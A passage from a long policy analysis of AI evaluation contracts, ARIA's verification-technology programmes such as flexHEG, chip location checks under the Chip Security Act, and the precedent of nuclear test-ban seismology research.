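The centre still publishes its methods and some of its findings on Chinese models. All the 2026 model assessments in NIST's list of the centre's news concern Chinese systems. These assessments have also become narrower, and Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told the centre to study both in its AI plan.

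This pattern fits the fear that officials are protecting American companies from embarrassment, but there are more innocent explanations. Publishing some results on hacking would help attackers. American developers also share unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the centre published unflattering results, whereas it can download Chinese open-weight models without permission. The second explanation is not reassuring, because it means the centre's access to American models may depend on withholding unflattering results.

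Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that published results help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese systems (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and asked only that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible".

### Reporting to the White House

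Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions. The evidence is thin, since an informal arrangement may leave no document to check, but it is consistent with events earlier in the year, when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the technology days before, but Transformer found that the tests seemed to have little influence on the decision, which senior presidential advisers and cabinet members were fighting over.

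The critics in the Associated Press report worry that the White House could politicise the centre's judgements, and that staff might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence has some force, because a careful test does little good if the people making the decision never read the results, and the old arrangement hadn't prevented that. There is less evidence of extra money, since the yearly allocation was still $10 million in November.

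AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the British prime minister's AI adviser too. Yet AISI still publishes, and the documents accompanying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models list weaknesses it found. Transformer found none credited to the American centre in those documents. Being close to the head of government therefore needn't stop a testing body from publishing its findings. The American centre's problem is that it reports to the White House while also having no permanent director, no legal mandate and a restriction on what it may publish.

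Even if a contractor delivers a sound test and an honest report, an official might soften the conclusion before anyone senior sees it. American conflict-of-interest rules would not catch this, because they cover only the supplier's side.

### What can a contractor do when its client stops publishing?

The best time to deal with the problem is before signing, when a supplier could ask for the right to publish its methods and a summary of its results after, say, 90 days, unless the agency identifies a specific passage that would be dangerous to release. NIST might refuse, since it has four other suppliers on the same agreement. But few organisations can write good virology tests, so SecureBio may have more bargaining power than its size suggests.

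A supplier that has accepted a confidentiality clause has fewer options. It can publish separately funded work, provided it uses nothing confidential. It can also ask the agency's permission to warn the developer privately, which may get a fault fixed even if the public never hears of it. US law protects contractors' employees from retaliation if they tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it doesn't oblige NIST to place another order with their employer.

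A supplier can also protest by refusing further orders, but only if it can afford to because it has other income, such as SecureBio's European contract. A non-profit that had built a team around the American work would have to choose between keeping quiet and laying people off.

Some secrecy would have been necessary anyway. A detailed report on which pathogen-making steps a model explains well could guide a malicious reader. A short statement that a model had crossed a danger threshold carries much less risk, and contractors should try hardest to keep this kind of result publishable.

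Scale's experience suggests a different solution. Scale published results for more than 30 models while the centre's own reports on American models were missing. An organisation that exists mainly to warn the public may be better off doing joint research with donors' money and keeping its right to speak than earning a few hundred thousand dollars under a restrictive contract. The government income it would give up is modest, on SecureBio's figures.

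### Where demand may come from next

The June order could move work towards suppliers with security clearances. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The proposal would make assessors more independent of developers, but it would probably also send the work to large defence institutes and leave small AI safety groups to compete for subcontracts.

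Congress could increase demand more broadly. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. A House draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private organisations to audit models. Leading developers would have to retain a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Most of the new demand would then come from the companies being audited. The same may be true under the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors.

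*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three stronger proposals. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the regulator would need tests ready on a developer's schedule and might buy many of them from outside. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the regulator could compete with non-profits for the same specialists. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it. An evaluator that hired staff now for this work would need other funding to pay them until at least the middle of 2028.

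## ARIA and the funding of verification technology before any rule requires it

A company that builds verification technology may have no customers until a law or treaty takes effect, whereas evaluators waiting for Congress can already sell tests to AI companies and several governments. When no limit applies, the owner of a data centre gains nothing from a device that proves compliance, and the device costs money, uses power and could break. Companies therefore wait for a rule before they build, but legislators hesitate to require a device that nobody has shown to work.

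The problem is worse for some components than for others. AI companies already want to stop thieves from copying their models. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect this demand to produce tamper-resistant hardware without government help. They also describe two firms, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use protected areas of existing processors to create signed records of a model's training.

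A treaty would require two hostile governments to trust the same device, whereas commercial customers only have to trust their own supplier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that commercial designs usually fall short of what a treaty would require, because chip companies plan for weaker attackers and rush their products to market. Public money is therefore most useful for the features that only a treaty partner would want.

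A government can break the deadlock by paying for a prototype and for experts to attack it. Legislators could then debate a device they can inspect. The government could also order the first production units for its own data centres, which would give a manufacturer some income before any mandate. The United States similarly paid for seismology before it had a test-ban treaty to verify. ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, has mostly funded the earlier stage of studies and prototypes. The thesis behind ARIA's *Scaling Trust* requires that a programme's goal be unlikely to be achieved without the agency, and developing a device that has no customers easily meets that requirement.

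Waiting for a rule would also cause years of delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading AI chips, and that older chips would stay useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If governments signed a treaty in 2027 and manufacturers started work only then, chips without the hardware would remain competitive until some time between 2030 and 2035.

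### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

Both papers belong to a three-part report that ARIA commissioned, published in April 2025. It proposes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a set of open-source components that would sit around an AI chip and check its work against agreed rules. Outsiders would get a signed result of the check without seeing the developer's code or data. The guarantee is flexible because the parties could change the rules after the chip is in use.

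The guarantee processor, a small computer separate from the main AI chip, does the checking. It can draw on the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic and power use, and it signs a certificate if the work complied. A small processor is easier to inspect than a full AI chip, and its designers can publish every detail without revealing the chip maker's trade secrets. It is far too slow to repeat all the chip's calculations, but it can recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. An existing prototype uses detailed power measurements, which are hard to fake without altering the hardware but give only indirect evidence of what the chip is computing.

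The guarantee processor accepts a change to the rules only if enough of the named parties have signed it, for example five governments out of seven. This prevents any one government from tightening the rules and the chip's owner from deleting them.

A secure enclosure protects the chip and the guarantee processor from physical interference. The simpler version is tamper-evident, so opening it leaves a trace that an inspector can find. That is enough to deter a developer who wants to cheat in secret. A government willing to break the agreement openly won't care about a broken seal, so the stronger version disables the chip if someone tampers with it. A mesh of fine wires in the enclosure wall would detect a drill, and charged capacitors would then send a destructive surge through the chip. Another possibility is nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

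The interlock design places part of the system on the path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip, because otherwise the guarantee processor might have to rely on what the chip reports about itself. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put this part in the network interface controller, the card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia's server racks, which suggests that other organisations could also substitute their own.

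The card's position also lets it monitor how chips work together, which matters because each chip in a large training run, viewed alone, seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. But chips in the same server can exchange data over faster links that bypass the card, so the guarantee processor would have to check that traffic another way, such as by reading the chips' memory.

### Checking a limit on training

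If two countries agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a developer could claim that 80% of its data centre was serving customers when the whole building was training one model. It could also divide one long run into several and describe them as unrelated. The flexHEG system would address both by tracking all the computation that could have contributed to each piece of data.

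1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock then gives itself a new identity and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock counts its own chip's operations, using the chip's built-in counters, the code it runs or its power use.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a list of every chip that has contributed so far, with a count for each. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there.
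4. When the developer exports the finished model, the interlock attaches the list in a signed certificate.
5. An outside inspector checks that the signature comes from a genuine device, adds up the counts and compares the total with the limit. The inspector also examines a sample of enclosures for signs of tampering.

The interlocks exchange lists because running totals would count some work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000. A list covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, while chips in a large run typically exchange gigabytes.

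Outside data is harder to handle because a developer could stop just below the limit, save the half-trained model and bring it back as "training data" for a new run. The interlock therefore records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters. Either an auditor confirms that the data is what the developer says it is, or the system refuses it until the fingerprint is, say, three months old. With that delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by chaining runs. Honest developers often want to train on fresh data, so many would probably choose the auditor. They would then have to show an outsider some of their data, so the system protects privacy less completely than it first appears.

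The inspector would still learn nothing about the model's weights or the code that trained it. If the countries wanted to prevent violations as well as detect them, the guarantee processor could halt the chips at the limit. Neither version measures how dangerous a model is, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, as Gladstone conceded about its own thresholds. The parties could respond by lowering the limit through the update process, if enough of them agreed.

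### Cost and time

Petrie and Aarne propose an outside research project costing between $10 million and $100 million, divided into four parts.

| Part | Work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Adapt existing tamper-evident seals, locks and cameras to AI chips | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Study existing network cards, then design an open-source component | 12–44 |
| Record of computation | Create a language for describing training runs and ways to check the descriptions | About 24 |
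| Automated checks | Write software that decides from the record whether a run complied | At least 14 |

Together these come to 52–92 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, the staff would cost $13–23 million. The upper end of the budget would therefore leave a lot of money for manufacturing test chips, hiring people to attack them and trying a second design if the first failed. These figures are rough and don't include the work of joining the four parts together.

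The paper estimates that operators could have the components within two to four years if they fit existing data centres easily. Otherwise, everyone would have to wait for chip designers to build them into new products. The paper aims for a system ready by 2027 because AI companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may use the same hardware for years afterwards. A project started today would miss that date, since even the shortest estimate runs to the end of 2028.

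The equipment also has running costs. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1–2% increase in cost might be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. Encryption could use up much of that allowance. On Nvidia's H100 chip, encrypting everything sent to and from the main memory would take computing work equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the fast links between chips would take 3%, and the slower connection to the wider network only 0.5%. This difference is a strong reason to put the interlock in the network card, even though it would have access to less data there.

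### How well would it resist a government?

Physical security is the weakest part of the design. Petrie and Aarne believe that a determined government can probably break the best enclosures available today, and they can't say how much this would cost per chip. When they wrote, only four devices on sale held the top rating under FIPS-140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. AI chips are even harder to protect because they can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through a wall meant to keep tools out.

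Their main reply is that a country would need thousands of chips to train a forbidden model, and opening thousands of enclosures without leaving a trace is much harder than opening one. Cameras and intelligence agencies would add to the risk of getting caught. This is convincing for an agreement in which inspectors keep visiting, but much less so for one that must still hold after a government has expelled them. That government could take its time, and once its engineers had found a cheap way to open an enclosure, they could repeat it on every chip.

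Governments would also worry about backdoors, hidden flaws that let a device's maker spy on a chip or switch it off. Publishing the design helps, but reviewers can still miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards. Among other solutions, they suggest that two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor and that the chip lock down if the two disagree. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the system's price, which seems tolerable. However, either bloc could then disable the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. A third processor and a majority vote would reduce that danger, if the blocs could find a third supplier that both trusted.

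Research funding alone won't secure the cooperation of data centre operators. Replacing a network card depends less on Nvidia than redesigning the chip would, but the operator still has to install the new card and may have to give up its own systems for managing and encrypting traffic. Funding can pay for a demonstration that the device works, but getting owners to use it takes either a mandate or a customer willing to pay extra for verified computing.

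### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's larger programme in this area has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI for fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. Other AI systems would propose actions, and the gatekeeper would rely on mathematical proof that the actions met a safety specification. Such a proof can serve as verification technology because an outsider can check it without trusting or understanding the system that produced it.

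ARIA funded the theory first. Its *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. They include Alessandro Abate's work at Oxford on certifying AI agents and Radu Calinescu's at York on a framework for modelling and verifying uncertain systems. Together, the projects were meant to produce a single dissertation-length document defining the languages in which people and AI systems could write models, specifications and proofs.

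ARIA next planned to award £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine learning work. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. Then, in late 2025, it changed direction and cancelled this part of the programme. The teams were at least paid to prepare, unlike the bidders for NIST's chemistry and biology work. But a non-profit that had organised itself around winning the £18 million would have had to find other work quickly.

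The programme now focuses on using AI agents to prove that critical software is secure. Under its cybersecurity calls, "blue teams" work in eight-week cycles to build software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and a separate "red team" attacks those components. ARIA has promised to announce the winners of its first call and has since opened a rolling one.

The change of direction could help flexHEG, although ARIA doesn't give that as a reason. A guarantee processor would run a small amount of software that several wary governments would all have to trust. A proof that each government could check for itself would be better than any supplier's assurance.

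### Scaling Trust

The second programme, with nearly £50 million and three tracks, aims to let AI agents negotiate and keep agreements with other agents they have no reason to trust.

The first is the Arena, a competition in which AI systems will have to coordinate securely while others try to undermine them. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and promises a prize pool of several million pounds. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* shows that the launch has slipped from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027.

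The second track pays for open-source tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams, one more than the maximum in the original call. Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation run a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure. Tariq Elahi's team at Edinburgh is building an AI system that reasons about security when several agents interact, and Peter Gilbert's team at the RDI Foundation is testing how well agents can audit cryptographic protocols. Amanda Prorok, also at Cambridge, embeds watermarks in robots' movements. The other three projects are Project HAMMER at Multiscalar Intelligence, a manufacturing project at the company Matta, and Dovetail. In Dovetail, Samuele Marro of the Institute for Decentralized AI automates the design of rules for agents' interactions.

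The third track, for fundamental research, has begun with two teams, although the call allowed for up to twelve teams and three research centres. One topic is whether designers can build confidentiality into an AI model itself. Another is "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

Few results are available because most of this work started in 2026. The completed projects are short studies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In one, according to ARIA, Kleppmann examined supply-chain data that outsiders can verify cryptographically. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes another, in which Marro's team studied whether AI agents that distrust each other can write and follow their own contracts.

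Kleppmann and Marro both later won places in the second track. Because ARIA had commissioned the early studies to help shape the programme, this is a mild case of biased ground rules. It is fairly easy to excuse in research, since the people who had explored the subject were likely to be among the best applicants and the competition was open to anyone. ARIA could remove most of the doubt by publishing what each early study recommended, so that others could check whether the call favoured the researchers who wrote the studies.

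ARIA also gives smaller awards, initially up to £500,000, for speculative ideas. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes eleven projects on verifying physical objects. Two of them, at Sheffield and Imperial, study physically unclonable functions, which are objects whose random structure nobody can copy, so it can serve as a fingerprint. Petrie and Aarne suggest building one into the wall of a flexHEG enclosure, so that drilling through the wall would destroy the chip's secret key. The Sheffield team is using quantum dots and the Imperial team is using random pools of DNA, so neither project is close to a data-centre product.

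The two main programmes have about £109 million between them, six times the known value of AISI's contracts, but very little of it seems to go towards checking how companies develop AI. According to ARIA's public descriptions, none of the teams it has named is building a guarantee processor, although the low end of Petrie and Aarne's budget for one, roughly £7 million, is only about 7% of the money. ARIA may reasonably have preferred tools that companies can use immediately, since businesses already need secure software and trustworthy agents. But private investors are most likely to fund those tools anyway.

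### Grants, contracts and ownership

ARIA tends to use a contract when it needs a partner to deliver something for one of its programmes. Research calls can lead to either a contract or a grant. ARIA's purchasing plans (2026) list a £5 million contract for a partner in its Scaling Inference Lab, and they list the funding for a £27 million research programme on an artificial sense of smell as "grant and/or contract".

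Scaling Trust follows the same pattern. Teams in the second and third tracks receive grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting three to 18 months (ARIA, 2026). In its call for an Arena partner, ARIA sought an organisation that would act as an extension of its own staff and design, build and maintain the competition, which is much closer to buying a service.

Teams keep the rights to their work under either kind of agreement. ARIA takes no equity and generally doesn't ask for matching funds, according to its *How we work*. Scaling Trust also makes everything open source by default. A team can therefore own its code while letting anyone inspect and use it. This suits verification technology, because a foreign government would be unlikely to trust a device it couldn't examine.

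For hardware, the open licence matters more than ownership. If ARIA funded a chip tracker on its usual terms without requiring an open design, the company that built it would own a product that governments might soon make compulsory.

### Where is the chip?

Chip location verification is the technology of this kind closest to being required by law. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion in servers and AI technology to China. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check that exported chips are where they should be.

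One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message, since no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there.

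In practice the chip would be closer than 1,500 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious inspector would still use the full speed of light, in case a smuggler had a fast radio link. Servers in several cities would narrow the location further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

Delays can only make a chip look further away, so a quick reply is good evidence that it is close, but a slow reply proves almost nothing about its location. Five milliseconds lost in a congested network would add 750 kilometres to the estimated distance. An honest operator whose data centre has a poor connection might therefore look suspicious unless a server was nearby.

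A smuggler in Shenzhen couldn't pass the test by relaying the random number from Malaysia, because the detour would take too long. But a smuggler who extracted the secret key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place. Location checks therefore need some of the same physical security as flexHEG, but much less of it, because the key has to stay inside the chip but nobody has to monitor the chip's calculations.

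#### The state of the bill

In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators might add to the annual US defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. The department could choose between location signals, inspections and other methods, so the act would not guarantee sales for companies that make location technology.

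Rehman, who has no legal training, objects persuasively that the bill's "periodic" audits could follow a known schedule, so a smuggler could move the evidence before a visit. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by arriving at random or at short notice.

The committee's text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". It could require a tracker that had already been demonstrated, but not a better one still in the laboratory. A government that wants a strong mandate therefore has a reason to pay for development before the law passes.

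Legislators have had to judge feasibility on poor evidence. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

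So the case that the technology is feasible rests mainly on one legislator's memory of private conversations, and the main evidence against it comes from an industry that fears losing exports. A public trial would provide much better evidence. An agency could pay a team that sells neither chips nor trackers to install location checks on a few hundred chips, hire another team to fool the checks, and publish the error rates. This would probably cost very little compared with a mandate on every advanced chip the United States exports.

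### Would suppliers lobby for a mandate?

A company that has built a verification tool has a reason to campaign for a law that requires it. Three makers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, have already written to congressional leaders in support of the act. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state news agency's summary of an NBC report, says the companies argued that more reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. They also acknowledged that they would benefit.

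There is no sign that a government had paid these three companies to develop their products, so this was ordinary commercial lobbying. Public funding could make such a campaign more effective. A supplier could tell legislators that the state had already tested its device, and officials who had spent millions on the device might want it used. The supplier could still be right that a law was needed, but legislators would be hearing the same argument from two parties with a stake in it.

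Supporters of public funding can reply that open designs and several suppliers limit the danger. Competition keeps prices down and lets a government drop a supplier whose product fails. In a system like the one Aarne and Petrie describe, with rival blocs each providing a processor, no single company could control the whole market. But competition doesn't stop suppliers from lobbying, because they all gain if the law creates a market. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, for example, signed the same letter.

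Open designs are a better protection. If any manufacturer can build the device, the original team has less to gain from a mandate. But it would still have a head start, and an expensive certification process could leave it as the only approved supplier for years. A funder could reduce that advantage by paying a second company to build the device from the published design before any mandate takes effect. This would also show whether the published design was complete.

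Banning funded companies from speaking to legislators would be a mistake. They know the technology best, and the chip industry, which has at least as much money at stake, would keep lobbying against a mandate. A funder could instead require the funded companies to declare their public funding whenever they campaign for one. The agency that writes the technical requirements should keep these companies out of the drafting and have someone else test their claims. ARIA already uses a separate red team for such testing in its cybersecurity work.

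## Nuclear test detection: research paid for before the treaty

In 1959, the United States began funding research on how to verify a nuclear test ban, four years before the first test-ban treaty and 37 years before the comprehensive treaty, which most needed that research. This is a close precedent for funding AI verification hardware before any rule requires it. It also shows what happens when government-funded experts disagree with the government's conclusions.

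### The Geneva experts and the Berkner panel

Radioactive fallout made a ban on nuclear testing popular in the 1950s. Scientists could detect explosions in the atmosphere from their debris, sound and radio waves, but a deeply buried bomb gives off only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce. When Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban, they had data from just one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada called Rainier (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT).

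*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining over the number of monitoring posts. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, while two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land posts, which was supposed to work for explosions as small as about five kilotons.

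This consensus lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American diplomats told the Soviets that, according to data from new tests in Nevada, the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity, which might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 300. President Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner how to improve detection.

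The panel reported in March 1959. It recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and thought that extra unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart could identify 98% of one-kiloton events in earthquake zones. It also proposed spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. The government had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology in the United States, so $18 million was roughly a 25-fold increase, and Congress provided it. The panel included seismologists, who were recommending more money for their own field. Their advice was sound, but an official in 1959 would have struggled to find a qualified reviewer who didn't also stand to benefit.

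### The Vela programme

The Defense Department started the Vela research programme in September 1959 under its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). Vela Uniform dealt with underground tests, Vela Sierra with ground-based detection of explosions at high altitude and in space, and Vela Hotel with satellites. The satellites carried sensors for the light and electromagnetic pulses from a nuclear explosion, according to DARPA's *Vela*. The first pair went up in October 1963, within days of the first test-ban treaty taking effect.

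Seismology cost $202 million before 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Much of this paid for building and running large groups of instruments. ARPA's yearly budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and rose to $16 million in 1987. Universities received about $6 million a year of ARPA's money until 1983. These sums aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real fall in the 1970s was even steeper.

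Part of the early money paid for the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. At the end of the Second World War, most observatories had no properly calibrated instruments, so researchers couldn't reliably compare the strength of a signal at two stations. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey used Defense Department money to install matching instruments at about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States (National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*).

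The network recorded far more earthquakes than nuclear explosions, and its data helped to establish plate tectonics. Richards and Zavales credit the whole research effort with turning seismology into a modern quantitative science. The scientific benefits probably also made the network easier to build, because foreign observatories that might have refused to host an American bomb detector had good reason to accept a modern earthquake recorder.

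### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists start with P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior and arrive first. Their arrival times at several stations show where an event happened and how deep it was. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test.

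For the rest, the Geneva experts relied on the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The theory is right, but background noise often hides the first movement, and the method proved very unreliable.

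The method that worked compares P waves with surface waves, which spread across the Earth's surface. Explosions produce strong P waves but unusually weak surface waves. Seismologists measure each type on its own magnitude scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in wave size. In data from Nevada, earthquakes measured about 0.8 units higher on the surface-wave scale than explosions with equally strong P waves, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times as large.

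### From magnitude to yield

A treaty that limits the size of tests also requires an estimate of each explosion's yield, the energy it releases. The usual formula is

m = A + B × log₁₀(Y) + bias correction

where m is the magnitude of the P waves and Y is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that seismologists work out from explosions of known yield. The correction is necessary because the rock under some test sites absorbs more of the signal. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, possibly even partly molten, and weakens P waves a good deal. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits them well.

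Richards and Zavales give formulas that researchers later published for the two sites:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(Y)
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Suppose the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the limit the two countries agreed in 1974.

1. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08.
2. An analyst who used the Nevada formula without a correction would calculate (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67. Ten to the power of 2.67 is about 470, so a legal test would look like a violation of more than three times the limit.
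3. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.68, so the offset between the sites is 0.40. Subtracting 0.40 from the Soviet magnitude gives the right answer.
4. Subtracting only half the offset gives a magnitude of 5.88 and a yield of about 260 kilotons, which still looks like a serious violation.

The United States had evidence of this problem from its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

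The offset could also have made a treaty unequal. In 1960 American negotiators proposed allowing underground tests below magnitude 4.75, which they thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet side accepted the limit but not the proposed inspections. Magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, so the same limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union.

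### What the research achieved

Vela produced useful results within three years. By 1962 better records had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. With fewer suspicious events to inspect, the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between eight and ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three.

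Some of the research helped opponents of a ban. After a 1961 nuclear test in New Mexico, seismologists estimated the depth of the explosion at 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. The inspection rules that the Soviet Union had proposed would have required them to classify the explosion as an earthquake. Anyone funding verification research in the hope of a treaty should expect some findings like this, and has to publish them to be honest.

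In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The treaty had no verification system because each country expected to detect violations with its own equipment. Seismologists began to show the value of comparing surface waves with P waves only that year, too late to affect the negotiations. By the late 1960s their methods had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but countries later carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades.

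The comprehensive treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and the United States signed it that week. Its monitoring system was designed to have 170 seismic stations, the same number as in a 1960 plan based on the Geneva proposal. Some of the stations belong to a scientific network supported by the National Science Foundation. The research made the treaty easier to monitor, but Republican opposition has kept the Senate from approving ratification, as a reviewer of Sykes's *Silencing the Bomb* notes.

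### Was the obstacle technical or political?

In the early years, American officials gave Congress a much more pessimistic account of monitoring than later evidence supported. Richards and Zavales compare the 1959 testimony of Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, with what researchers found afterwards.

| Question | Romney's estimate, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
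| Smallest magnitude a dense network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Earthquakes a year in the USSR and China that analysts couldn't tell from a five-kiloton test | 100 to 500 | About zero |

All three errors made a ban look harder to verify. Romney had very few underground explosions to work from, and caution was reasonable, so the errors don't prove bad faith. But the historian Barth (1998) found in *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* that American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data. With so little evidence, experts on both sides could easily reach the answers their governments preferred.

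Participants in the later debate give different explanations for the delay. Thomas Cochran, a physicist who campaigned for a ban, thought that from the American perspective verification had been the main obstacle until Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 (*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1987). In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine blame the delay in the 1980s on the unwillingness of several administrations to stop testing new weapons. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the same campaigning organisation as Cochran, so neither was a neutral historian.

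The other side also had a serious argument. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that even an extensive network inside the Soviet Union could not guarantee the identification of every explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that some tests would always be too small to identify. In 1988 it judged that the United States could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence, but that below one or two kilotons a country might hide a muffled test among small earthquakes and mining blasts.

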